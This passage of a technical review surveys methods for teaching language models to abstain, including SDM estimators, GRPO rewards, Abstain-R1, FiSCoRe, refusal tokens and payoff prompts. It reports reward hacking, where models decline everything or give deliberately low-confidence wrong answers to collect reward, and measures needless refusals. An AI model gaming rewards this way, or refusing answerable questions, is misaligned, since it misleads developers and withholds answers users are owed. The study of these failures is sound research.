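Adding the model's own errors to training helped only in combination with the SDM loss. With the ordinary loss, it made no difference on Wikipedia and lowered the admitted share on Harvard sentences by 11 percentage points. This experiment therefore gives developers with a standard training setup no reason to expect a gain from adding the errors.

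Most of the improvement was a drop in needless abstention. The model ordered 92% to 96% of the sentences correctly under every kind of training, so the main difference was how many right answers the estimator accepted. On Wikipedia, the estimator rejected about 41% of the right answers after training with the ordinary loss alone, and about 25% after training with the SDM loss and the model's own errors.

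The estimator also accepted more wrong answers. Per hundred Wikipedia sentences, the number of right answers it accepted rose from 55 to 70, and the number of wrong ones from about 1 to about 1.5. In the second run, the figures were 71 and about 2. The change is clearly worthwhile if a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right one does good. But a target of 0.95 corresponds to a penalty of 19, and at that penalty the rounded figures are too imprecise to show whether the change helped.

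Marginal accuracy hides these errors because so few of the answers were wrong. The estimator was supposed to identify at least 95% of the wrong answers in the high-reliability region, where it gave a verdict. On Wikipedia it identified only 14% to 26% of them and judged the rest to be right. Wrong answers in this region made up only 1% to 2% of all answers, but the model got only about 7% of all its answers wrong.

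It is not clear why the SDM loss mattered so much. The model's own errors may lie close to right answers and so shorten the runs of matching neighbours, unless the SDM loss keeps the two apart. The similarity figures partly fit this explanation. For right answers in the calibration data, the average q fell from 362 to 240 when the model's own errors were added to training with the ordinary loss, and rose from 387 to 506 when they were added with the SDM loss. But in the second run with the SDM loss, the average was only 276, and the admitted share was just as high because the search chose a lower cut-off.

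Only the full combination was run twice, and each result depends on a single estimator with one random starting point. The later experiments show how much that starting point can matter.

### Contrastive training against training on right answers

The November 2026 version drops both the SDM loss and the errors generated during training, so it does not test the earlier result about combining them. It compares contrastive-masking with ordinary SFT on right answers only. Schmaltz also raised the target accuracy to 0.99, added Google's small model Gemma 4 E2B, and trained each model twice with each method. Each result is an average over six estimators that started from different random values.

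These are the Wikipedia results, with both runs where there were two.

| Model and training | Sentences ordered correctly | Admitted share |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5, no fine-tuning | 27% | 0% |
| Phi-3.5, right answers only | 92%, 91% | under 0.1%, 0% |
| Phi-3.5, contrastive | 93%, 90% | 9%, 8% |
| Gemma, no fine-tuning | 0.2% | 63% |
| Gemma, right answers only | 90%, 94% | 0%, 0% |
| Gemma, contrastive | 94%, 94% | 5%, 4% |

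Contrastive-masking did not make the models noticeably worse at the task, although the wrong sentences in the data could have taught them to make mistakes if the mask had failed. The estimators accepted some answers after contrastive training but almost none after training on right answers alone. On the Harvard sentences, they accepted 11% and 26% of answers from the contrastively trained Phi-3.5 and none from the version trained only on right answers.

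Gemma without fine-tuning is the worst model in the table but has the highest admitted share, 63%. It got almost every sentence wrong, and nearly all of that 63% consists of answers the estimators confidently classified as wrong. They confidently classified only about 0.2% of its answers as right, and some of those were wrong, so a user would get almost nothing from this model.

The admitted share counts both "right" and "wrong" verdicts, so it is close to the share of answers a user receives only if the model is rarely wrong. After fine-tuning, nearly all admitted verdicts are "right", and the admitted share is close to ordinary coverage. A developer comparing models of different ability should count only the answers that the estimator accepts as right.

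Even for the contrastively trained Phi-3.5, the estimator rejected about 90% of the right Wikipedia answers. Of every hundred answers, a user would receive about 93 right and 7 wrong without the estimator, but only about 9 right and almost none wrong with it. Rejecting so many answers is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about 13 times as much harm as a right one does good. The target of 0.99 implies a penalty of 99, which justifies this much caution, but few uses require it.

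The averages hide large differences between estimators. In the first contrastive run, the six estimators for Phi-3.5 admitted 79, 144, 124, 57, 4 and 63 of the 720 Harvard sentences, or from under 1% to 20%. The language model and its answers were the same each time, so the differences came from the estimators alone. The gaps of 11 and 16 points between single Harvard runs in the earlier experiments could therefore be partly due to chance.

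The results from those six estimators also show how strict the marking is. Their accuracy on admitted sentences averaged 94%, below the 99% target, but all the errors came from two answers. One was "Soap can wash away most dirt", where the original reads "Soap can wash most dirt away". The other differed from the original only in capitalizing "June", which the original had wrongly left in lower case. The average also gives each estimator equal weight, including the one that admitted four sentences and got one wrong. Across all six estimators, 460 of the 471 admitted verdicts were correct, or about 98%.

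The comparison between the two kinds of training is harder to interpret because the estimator read the models' activity at different points. The prompt for the contrastively trained models asked for a verdict after the sentence, and the estimator read their activity where that verdict begins. The prompt for the models trained only on right answers didn't include a verdict, and the estimator read their activity at the end of the sentence. A model that is about to write "Yes" or "No" may have gathered the relevant information at that point, so some of the advantage could come from where the estimator read the activity instead of from what the model had learned.

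### The same sentences for every model

Each fine-tuned model makes different mistakes, so differences in admitted share can reflect the answers as well as the training. To remove the effect of the answers, Schmaltz also trained and tested estimators on a fixed set of sentences, half right and half wrong, that was the same for every model. The results for Phi-3.5, again with a target of 0.99, were as follows.

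| Training | Wikipedia | Harvard sentences | Shifted Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 52% | 66% | 10% |
| Right answers only | 63%, 64% | 79%, 73% | 8%, 17% |
| Contrastive | 72%, 78% | 76%, 79% | 18%, 36% |

The accuracy of the admitted verdicts rounded to 100% throughout. The estimator worked on Phi-3.5 without any fine-tuning, which supports Schmaltz's conclusion that an SDM estimator does not strictly require a specially trained language model. The Gemma results are less encouraging, because without fine-tuning its admitted share on the fixed Wikipedia sentences was below 1%. That share reached 41% in one run fine-tuned on right answers only and 82% in one contrastive run.

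Contrastive training still helped on the fixed Wikipedia sentences, but for Phi-3.5 it added 8 to 15 points to a base of more than 60%. On the fixed Harvard sentences there was no clear gain. The near-total failure of training on right answers alone therefore appears only when the estimators judge the models' own writing.

The models' own errors seem much harder to recognise than the fixed ones. When the estimators had to judge every sentence, they identified about 98% of the wrong sentences in the fixed Wikipedia set, but only 56% to 65% of the wrong sentences that the fine-tuned Phi-3.5 models wrote. A developer who tests an estimator only on ready-made errors will overestimate how well it works on a model's output.

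The last column of the table comes from Wikipedia sentences that differ systematically from those in the training data. When the models wrote their own answers to these, the estimators rejected almost everything. They admitted 0.2% or less for every fine-tuned model in the 2026 experiments, and at most about 2% in the 2025 experiments. The models' accuracy had hardly dropped, and they still ordered 86% to 92% of the sentences correctly, so nearly all of these abstentions were needless. The estimator responded to the sentences being unfamiliar, but it had no information about whether the model could handle them. Labelling a few hundred of the new sentences and adding them to the estimator's examples might help, though neither version tests this.

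### How far the results carry

The two versions give very different results for apparently the same method. With contrastive-masking and the ordinary loss, the estimator admitted 56% of Phi-3.5's Wikipedia answers in 2025 and 8% to 9% in 2026. The stricter target may not explain much of this difference. In 2026 Schmaltz also reports a looser rule, which starts with the region for 0.99, removes the examples in it, and searches the remainder for further regions at 0.98, 0.97 and so on. Accepting every region down to 0.95 raised the admitted share in the first contrastive run only from 9.2% to 9.5%. A single region set directly at 0.95 might have admitted more, because removing the easiest examples first makes it harder to find another region.

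Other settings changed as well. Schmaltz updated all of Phi-3.5's parameters in 2025 but used LoRA in 2026, which takes less compute and trains a small set of added parameters. The 2026 estimators also trained for 500 passes through the data instead of 200 and averaged six starting points instead of using one. Any of these changes could have contributed to the difference in results, so the figures from the two versions do not belong in one ranking.

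The looser rule also weakens the case for contrastive training on Gemma. With regions down to 0.95, the estimators from the two runs admitted 3.7% and 0.6% of its Wikipedia answers after training on right answers only, and 5.0% and 3.6% after contrastive training. On the Harvard sentences, they admitted 6.4% and 0.3% after training on right answers only, and 3.8% and 10% after contrastive training. The better run on right answers only did about as well as the weaker contrastive run on Wikipedia, and better than the weaker contrastive run on the Harvard sentences. For Phi-3.5, the contrastive advantage held at both targets, in both runs and on both sets of sentences.

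The best-supported finding is that SFT can include wrong answers without making the model worse at its task, if a mask excludes their content from the loss. This probably also makes the model's right answers easier for an SDM estimator to recognise, at least for Phi-3.5. The claim that using the model's own errors helps further rests on one version of the paper, one model and the SDM loss, which Schmaltz did not use in the revision.

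It is unclear whether any of this would work for factual questions. In word ordering, the prompt contains everything the model needs, and a careful reader can often spot a wrong answer such as "Neat plans without fail luck", but a wrong birthday looks exactly like a right one. The model's internal activity may still differ between right and wrong factual answers, as An and colleagues' probe suggests, but the difference is likely to be fainter. Researchers also can't label factual answers by comparing them with a known original sentence, as they can in word ordering.

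All of these experiments come from one researcher, who invented the SDM estimator and works at Reexpress AI, which publishes software for it. The code is public, so others can check the results on small models with little compute. The most informative repetition would give every model the same prompt and read its activity at the same point. It would then add the model's own errors under each loss, with several training runs and several estimators for each. It would also report how many right and wrong answers reach the user, because a model that gets nothing right can still have the highest admitted share.

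## Reinforcement learning that rewards declining

In reinforcement learning, unlike in SFT, the model writes its own responses. A program or another model gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Whether the model learns to decline therefore depends on the reward for declining.

Most of the studies below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The model responds to the same question several times, and each response i gets an advantage,

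A_i = (r_i − mean)/(standard deviation),

where r_i is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a model responds eight times to a hard maths problem, with one right answer, five wrong ones and two replies of "I don't know". The table compares a reward that only gives credit for right answers with one that also subtracts a point for each wrong answer.

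| Response | Reward, right answers only | Advantage | Reward with a penalty of 1 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (1) | 1 | 2.6 | 1 | 2.1 |
| Wrong (5) | 0 | −0.4 | −1 | −0.7 |
| "I don't know" (2) | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.7 |

The first reward makes both "I don't know" and wrong answers less likely. The six attempts have an average advantage of 0.13, so the model learns to attempt such problems more often, even though five of the attempts were wrong. With the penalty, the attempts' average advantage is −0.24, so the model learns to decline more often.

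If the model gets a problem wrong every time, the first reward is 0 for every response. All the advantages are then 0, so the model learns nothing from the problem, not even to stop guessing.

### Reasoning training and AbstentionBench

In June 2025, Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on the 20 datasets of AbstentionBench. They compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the instruction-tuned models they were built from. The reasoning models were more accurate, but their abstention dropped by an average of 24%. The drop also appeared in maths and science, the subjects that reasoning training emphasises. When s1.1 could reason for longer, its accuracy rose and its abstention recall stayed level or fell. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

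The 24% figure is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning, because both reasoning models learned through SFT on reasoning written by other models. The Tülu 3 models are a better test, because their developers released a checkpoint after each training stage. Abstention recall rose on most kinds of question during SFT and preference tuning, then fell after reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. On questions with missing context, recall had already dropped sharply during SFT. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few such questions.

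These models are now old. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison for six pairs of open models, most of them newer, including Qwen3 32B and Olmo 3.1 32B. It used 500 questions from AbstentionBench and 500 from a set that includes school maths problems with one fact removed. The reasoning versions again did worse at abstaining, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing. The main statistic is the gap between accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions. This gap was wider for the reasoning models, but part of the difference could come from their higher accuracy on answerable questions.

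The evidence on larger closed models comes from other tests. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), GPT 5.4 declined fewer instructions for robots as its reasoning effort increased. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight recent models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with and without the right option. With the right option present, the models declined between 0% and 63% of the questions. Replacing it with a wrong one raised the rate by only 5 percentage points on average. The most cautious model, OpenAI's Astra, went from 63% to 74%, a d′ of about 0.3. So not every recent model is too eager to answer, but on this test the models were poor at telling which questions to decline.

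### Paying for a statement of what is missing

*Abstain-R1*, from April 2026, describes a model trained with a reward for declining unanswerable questions and saying what is missing. The researchers started from Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, a small open model. They fine-tuned it on about 4,600 examples in which a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, reasoned about a question and then answered it or declined with an explanation. They then applied GRPO to maths problems, about 30% of them unanswerable, with this reward:

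| Question | Response | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Right answer | 1 |
| Answerable | Wrong answer | 0 |
| Answerable | "I don't know" | −1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know", with a correct statement of what is missing | 1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know", with an incorrect statement | 0.3 |
| Unanswerable | Any answer | 0 |

A response in the required format earns one more point. A second small model judges the statement by comparing it with a reference.

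The reward implies a threshold. Let u be the chance that a question is unanswerable, p the chance that the model gets it right if it is answerable, and s the chance that the model correctly states what is missing. Declining pays more than answering when

u(0.3 + 0.7s) − (1 − u) > (1 − u)p.

With p = 0.6 and s = 0.8, the model should decline when u is above 0.65. If it is certain that the question has an answer, u is 0 and even a hopeless guess gets a higher reward than declining. The reward therefore trains the model to decline unanswerable questions, but not answerable questions whose answers it doesn't know.

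The table gives results on the researchers' own test. Here d′ measures how well each version tells unanswerable questions from answerable ones.

| Version | Answerable: right | Wrong | Declined | Unanswerable: declined | Declined and correctly explained | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8% | 32.4% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% | −0.4 |
| Five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 26.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% | 1.0 |
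| SFT only | 55.4% | 27.3% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% | 1.0 |
| SFT with added maths problems | 47.1% | 28.8% | 24.1% | 78.4% | 63.6% | 1.5 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 53.3% | 34.2% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% | 1.5 |
| No unanswerable questions in training | 67.5% | 32.0% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% | 0.9 |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 22.4% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% | 1.3 |

When trained without unanswerable questions, the model almost never declined to answer. Compared with that version, Abstain-R1 gave about 10 fewer right answers and 10 fewer wrong ones per hundred answerable questions, so about half of its abstentions on those questions were probably needless. But it declined 68% of the unanswerable questions instead of 4%.

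The researchers conclude that their full method gives the best trade-off. It gave more right answers than any other version that learned to abstain, but two versions were better at telling which questions to decline. One of these used reinforcement learning alone but rarely explained what was missing, so the SFT stage seems to have mattered mainly for the explanations.

The test questions come from the same collections as the SFT examples, which favours the trained versions. The gain was smaller on Abstain-QA, which the model had not trained on. Abstain-R1 declined 40.1% of the unanswerable questions there, up from 30.0%, and 16.8% of the answerable ones, up from 15.3%. A later section covers its results on an independent benchmark.

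### A reward that makes always declining the best policy

When Abstain-R1 removed the −1 penalty for declining an answerable question, the model declined 36.2% of the answerable questions instead of 20.4%, and its share of right answers fell from 57.2% to 46.1%. It also declined more of the unanswerable questions, 82.4%. The d′ stayed at 1.3, so the penalty had made the model answer more often without changing its ability to distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

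With a harsher reward, declining everything can become the best policy. Suppose the museum assistant trains on 100 questions. It classifies 50 as answerable, 15 of them wrongly, and the other 50 as unanswerable, 10 of them wrongly. When it attempts an answerable question, it is right 80% of the time. The reward is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, 1 for declining an unanswerable question and 0 for declining an answerable one. The last three columns show the total reward for this design and for two versions that penalize declining an answerable question.

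| Policy | Right | Wrong | Unanswerable declined | Answerable declined | No charge | Charge of 0.5 | Charge of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 36 | 64 | 0 | 0 | −28 | −28 | −28 |
| Decline what looks unanswerable | 28 | 22 | 40 | 10 | 46 | 41 | 36 |
| Always decline | 0 | 0 | 55 | 45 | 55 | 32.5 | 10 |

With no penalty for declining, the assistant gets the most reward by declining every question, even though it can tell the two kinds of question apart fairly well. Any penalty above about 0.26 makes the selective policy better.

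The penalty for declining can also be too high. Under the earlier rule, a penalty of 1 gives the assistant no reason to decline an answerable question when it doesn't know the answer. With a penalty of 0.5, it should still decline such a question if its chance of being right is below 25%.

It is best to check for this early in training, because once the assistant declines a question in every response of a group, all the rewards are equal and the advantages are 0. GRPO then has no answer to reinforce, and the developer may have to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

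### The semantic confidence reward

A developer can also reward a model for judging its own consistency, without labelling which questions it should decline. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, call their version FiSCoRe. It works as follows:

1. The model answers a question ten times and adds "sure" or "unsure" to each answer.
2. A separate language model puts answers with the same meaning into one group.
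3. A response earns the confidence reward if it says "sure" and its group has at least five answers, or says "unsure" and its group has fewer.
4. A response with the right answer also earns an accuracy reward, whichever label it has.

The total is a weighted sum of these two rewards and one for the correct format. In testing, "unsure" counts as an abstention.

Suppose six of the ten answers to a question are "1912", three are "1921" and one is "1907". The model earns the confidence reward for "1912, sure" and for "1921, unsure", but not for "1921, sure". Earlier methods gave the whole question one confidence label, whichever answer the model gave. The cut-off of five in ten roughly corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%, and so to a penalty of 1. Like other measures of agreement, the confidence reward also favours "sure" when the model consistently makes the same mistake.

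An and Xu trained on ParaRel, the set of short factual questions used for R-Tuning, and tested on other sets as well. They give separate scores out of 100 for answering known questions and for declining unknown ones, each combining precision and recall. These are the results for Llama 3 8B.

| Method | ParaRel: answering | ParaRel: declining | TriviaQA: answering | TriviaQA: declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
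| Prompt with examples of declining | 62.1 | 64.3 | 69.8 | 32.6 |
| R-Tuning | 78.3 | 79.6 | 47.7 | 51.5 |
| GRPO with one confidence label per question | 70.9 | 77.3 | 70.5 | 60.2 |
| FiSCoRe | 83.3 | 67.1 | 82.6 | 62.0 |

R-Tuning was better at declining on the data it had trained on, but it declined far too often on TriviaQA, where its accuracy was 26%, compared with the original model's 68%. FiSCoRe kept accuracy there at 62%. It also had the best combined score on Natural Questions and SciQ, and results were similar for Qwen2.5 7B. Part of the advantage on ParaRel came from better answers, since accuracy rose from 49% to 59%.

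The accuracy reward is essential. When An and Xu set its weight to zero, the model declined almost every question. It could earn the full confidence reward by giving low-confidence wrong answers and calling each one "unsure".

### Rewards for stated confidence

A finer version of this reward has the model state its confidence as a number. In July 2026, Tan and colleagues compared several such rewards, each with one formula for right answers and another for wrong ones. If a model has a chance c of being right and reports it honestly, its expected reward is

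E(c) = c × (reward if right) + (1 − c) × (reward if wrong).

The rewards they consider safe meet two main conditions. Honest reporting must earn the most, and E(c) must never fall as c rises. Otherwise the model can earn more by making the deliberate errors described earlier or by replying "Unknown" at zero confidence.

| Reward | If right | If wrong | E(c) | E(0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 1 | 0 | c | 0.30 |
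| Brier-1 | 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | c² | 0.09 |
| Brier-2 | 1 − 2(1 − c)² | −2c² | c(2c − 1) | −0.12 |
| Log-1 | 1 + ln c | ln(1 − c) | c + c ln c + (1 − c) ln(1 − c) | −0.31 |
| Brier score alone | −(1 − c)² | −c² | −c(1 − c) | −0.21 |

Answering "Unknown" with zero confidence earns 0 under all five rewards. With Brier-2, this earns more on average than an honest attempt whenever the chance of being right is below 50%, and with Log-1, whenever it is below about 65%. With the Brier score alone, it never earns less than an honest attempt.

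Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B with each reward and tested the resulting models on two datasets. The first, a modified version of HotpotQA, contains questions about supplied texts, but for many questions they removed one or both of the relevant texts. The second, DeepMath, is a set of hard maths problems. The table shows the share of right answers.

| Reward | Both texts present | One missing | Both missing | DeepMath, easiest third |
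|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 63% | 43% | 21% | 53% |
| Brier-1 | 63% | 42% | 20% | 51% |
| Brier-2 | 53% | 23% | 10% | 0% |
| Log-1 | 20% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| Brier score alone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Brier-2 rewards a deliberately false answer as much as "Unknown", so it is unsafe even for a developer who wants a threshold of 50% and might welcome "Unknown" below that level. With this reward, the model stopped giving right answers altogether on DeepMath. An unsafe reward does not always do such damage, since Brier-2 hardly changed accuracy on an easier set of maths problems.

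To tell abstentions from mistakes, Tan and colleagues had two other language models sort the responses of two newer models, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 4 E2B, into answers, abstentions and claims that the question was unanswerable. A version of the logarithmic reward that put about a fifth of the weight on confidence kept abstentions rare and accuracy close to that achieved by rewarding only right answers.

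Models rewarded only for right answers were the most overconfident, while Brier-1 gave good calibration on the easier maths set with almost no loss of accuracy. One reward that meets the safety conditions, c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, still reduced accuracy on the easiest DeepMath problems to 33%.

### Recognising an unanswerable question but still answering

Reinforcement learning should work better if the model already has some internal sign that a question is unanswerable. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025; published at AAAI 2026) looked for such a sign in five open reasoning models. The models declined only 17% to 54% of unanswerable maths problems. On the rest, they invented the missing facts or kept reasoning until they reached their length limit.

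The researchers interrupted the failed attempts and asked for an immediate answer. In over half of the cases where the model had been stuck in long reasoning, it declined at one or more interruptions. It could often explain the flaw too, but by asking for an explanation, the researchers had already revealed that the problem was unanswerable. Probes give stronger evidence. By the end of the reasoning, most could distinguish answerable from unanswerable problems with over 80% accuracy. When Liu and colleagues used a probe to decide when to encourage abstention, the weakest model's abstention rate rose from 17% to 61%, and its accuracy on answerable problems fell by only about one percentage point.

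*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu et al., 2026) examined why such a signal may not lead to abstention. It compared ten models' scores for the most likely first word of an answer and the most likely first word of an abstention. The difference between the two scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones.

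They then traced the difference to individual components of each network. About 5% of the components had a clear effect on whether the model answered. Those that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers, and those that favour abstaining tend to act later and are often too weak to reverse the result. Amplifying the later ones mostly reduced willingness to answer. The share of unanswerable questions that were answered fell from 30% to 20%, but the share of answerable questions that were declined rose from 32% to 42%.

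A small network that took each component's contribution as a separate input did better. It cut the share of answerable questions declined from 32% to 13%. Judging from its overall accuracy, it answered about 25% of the unanswerable ones, so d′ rose from 1.0 to 1.8. The same kind of network showed almost no improvement when its inputs came from randomly chosen components outside the circuit. The models therefore contain more information about answerability than they use. Nguyen and colleagues did not compare models before and after reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether rewarding only right answers strengthens the early push towards answering.

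Tsvilodub and colleagues found a similar gap in the text of models' reasoning. On unanswerable questions, the models first mentioned the missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning, then carried on. Their reward, SURE, discourages this:

r = 0.5 + 0.5 × correct − 0.5 × (n − k)/n,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer or a right abstention and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the first sentence that mentions missing information. If a model notices the gap in sentence 5 and declines after sentence 8, it earns 0.81. If it continues to sentence 20 before declining, it earns 0.63, and if it then answers anyway, 0.13. A model could also raise its reward by mentioning the gap later, but in training the reasoning became shorter instead.

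The experiments compared SURE with two simpler rewards, training four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on a mixture of questions, about 60% of them unanswerable. One of the simpler rewards credited only correct responses, including abstentions, and the other also penalised long reasoning. All three rewards increased abstention on unanswerable questions. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 percentage points with SURE, 2 with the plain reward and 9 with the length penalty. SURE also made the reasoning 44% shorter. For a developer who doesn't need shorter reasoning, adding unanswerable questions to the training data and rewarding correct abstentions may be enough.

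## Changing the abstention rate after training

A dose tool for nurses and a brainstorming aid for novelists need different thresholds for abstaining, but retraining a model for each would be expensive. A developer can instead change the abstention rate while the model runs by using a special token the model learned in training, rewording the prompt, or applying a separate rule that withholds answers with low confidence scores.

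### Refusal tokens

Jain and colleagues, whose tests of contrast examples appear in an earlier section, build an adjustable control into the model during SFT:

1. The developer puts a refusal token in front of every example response that declines, and a response token in front of every one that answers.
2. The model learns to produce one of these tokens first and then to continue with matching text.
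3. When a user asks a question, the system reads the probability that the model gives to the refusal token.
4. If that probability is above a chosen cut-off, T, the system starts the response with the refusal token. Otherwise it starts with the response token.

Suppose the refusal token has a probability of 0.3 when a visitor asks about the museum's Sunday hours. With T at 0.5 the model would make up an answer, and with T at 0.2 it would decline. Lowering T therefore makes the model abstain more, which is the opposite of the effect of lowering a confidence threshold.

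The model can also learn a separate token for each reason to decline. The table shows the share of each type of question that Llama 3 8B declined after training on CoCoNot, including the dataset's contrast examples. In the rows without a cut-off, the model chose its first token as usual.

| Version | Contrast (should be answered) | Treats the model as a person | Indeterminate | Other three types, average |
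|---|---|---|---|---|
| No token | 18.2% | 84.0% | 80.4% | 91% |
| One refusal token | 13.3% | 87.8% | 85.8% | 94% |
| One refusal token, T = 0.1 | 22.8% | 93.8% | 88.5% | 97% |
| Category tokens | 11.6% | 85.2% | 85.6% | 91% |
| Category tokens, T = 0.1 for two types | 11.9% | 90.1% | 93.6% | 93% |

With a single token, the low cut-off made the model decline more questions of every kind, including ones it should have answered. With category tokens, Jain and colleagues lowered the cut-off only for indeterminate questions and those that treat the model as a person. The model then declined more of both types, and needless refusals hardly changed. The comparison somewhat favours the category tokens, because the researchers chose 0.1 as the best cut-off for those two tokens using the same questions they tested on.

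Even without a cut-off, adding the token made the model decline more of the questions it should decline, whether or not the training data included contrast examples. Needless refusals fell from 18.2% to 13.3% with those examples but rose from 31.8% to 32.9% without them. The effect also varied by model. With contrast examples, the token lowered needless refusals from 19.1% to 11.4% in Llama 3.1 8B but raised them from 12.1% to 14.5% in a Mistral model.

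Category tokens should let a developer adjust abstention without weakening safety refusals, which a single token cannot do. On XSTest, turning off the single token cut refusals of harmless prompts from 16.4% to 5.6%, but it also cut refusals of unsafe prompts from 90.5% to 63.5%. With category tokens, the model still sometimes chose a non-safety token for a safety prompt. The first token also does not fully control the response. In one test, the model declined in 46 of the 323 responses that began with the response token.

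### Prompts that state a payoff

Changing the prompt needs no training and works on closed models. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt with three parts: a request for the model's confidence, the points for each outcome, and five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. In the main version, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.4. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the model is more than 70% sure.

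The researchers tested the I-CALM prompt on PopQA's 14,267 factual questions and asked the model for a best guess after each abstention. One comparison prompt allowed the model to say "I don't know". Another asked the model for its confidence, and the researchers then kept only its most confident answers, so that the share of questions answered matched I-CALM's.

| Model and method | Coverage | Selective risk | Needless abstention rate |
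|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, permission to decline | 29.0% | 22.0% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5 mini, confidence cut-off | 56.4% | 32.3% | 17.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, permission to decline | 70.4% | 32.5% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, confidence cut-off | 70.6% | 33.0% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, I-CALM | 70.6% | 32.2% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, permission to decline | 0.2% | 12.1% | 99.4% |
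| Llama 3 8B, confidence cut-off | 44.7% | 57.1% | 36.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, I-CALM | 44.7% | 51.5% | 19.5% |

Permission to decline affected the three models very differently, and Llama 3 8B stopped answering almost entirely. Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM improved the targeting of abstentions by an average of 28.7% over the confidence cut-off. Targeting here is the share of wrong answers a model declines minus the share of right answers it declines. Most of the average gain comes from Llama 3 8B, the oldest and weakest of the three, which improved by 78%. Gemini improved by 16%, and GPT-5 mini got 8% worse.

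The prompt changed how often GPT-5 mini declined to answer, but the model did not follow the stated point values. Raising the reward for "I don't know" from 0.2 to 0.8 moves the break-even confidence from 60% to 90%, so coverage, the share of questions answered, should have fallen. Instead it rose from 58.9% to 60.5%, and accuracy on attempted questions stayed near 62%. In another test, the researchers raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 points, which makes answering worthwhile only above about 99% confidence. Selective risk, the share of attempted answers that were wrong, rose from 41.8% to 42.5%.

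*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* separates the effect of offering abstention from the effect of the threshold. It tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from different stages of training. At a stated threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 points. Without it, some models declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent. In one model this happened on up to 40% of the questions.

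In a further test, the prompt told the models the probability that their answer was right and asked whether to give that answer. Their choices still hardly depended on the threshold, so poor confidence estimates cannot be the whole explanation.

Larger models respond more, as experiments by Kalai and by Kumaran and their colleagues showed, but they also miss the stated target. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) told 11 frontier models about penalties of up to 100 points, and *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* describes the resulting change in abstention as only partial. It also cites evidence that an instruction to abstain matters more than the size of the penalty. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) makes this comparison with penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2 points. A developer can increase abstention by stating a payoff, but should measure the result instead of assuming that "90%" in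 the prompt produces 90% accuracy.

### Abstention caused by the wording of the prompt

Even an extra answer option can make a model decline to answer. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three recent models logic problems, each with a set of facts and a conclusion to mark true or false. Every problem had a definite answer. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average.

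The meaning of the word hardly mattered. When the third option was "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose it almost as often, and one model's response described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. The same change had little effect on four-option questions, where the models chose "Unknown" at most 7.4% of the time. The effect was also weaker in the larger instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 4.

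When Ling and colleagues removed the option to decline, the models correctly answered about 66% of the problems they had declined. The researchers conclude that the models can solve problems they decline, but guessing would get half of these right. If the models solved some and guessed the rest, they solved only about a third. At 66% accuracy, declining is the better choice once a wrong answer loses more than about 2 points. The random words are stronger evidence of a prompt effect, because a word like "Triangular" doesn't suggest that a problem lacks an answer.

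Users can cause similar shifts without meaning to. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), when the evidence was neutral, a user insisting on a claim raised abstention by 41 percentage points in gpt-oss and 21 in Qwen3.5, but barely changed it in Gemma. The user's message also asked the model to confirm the claim, which may have caused part of the rise. A developer who sets an abstention rate using neutrally worded test questions may therefore see a different rate with real users.

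### Combining an instruction with a gate

Some systems add a second check outside the model. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) combines an instruction to abstain with a gate that blocks poorly supported answers. The gate averages three scores from 0 to 1: agreement among three sampled answers, similarity to the answer after rewording the question, and overlap between the answer's words and the supplied text. It blocks the answer if the average is below 0.45.

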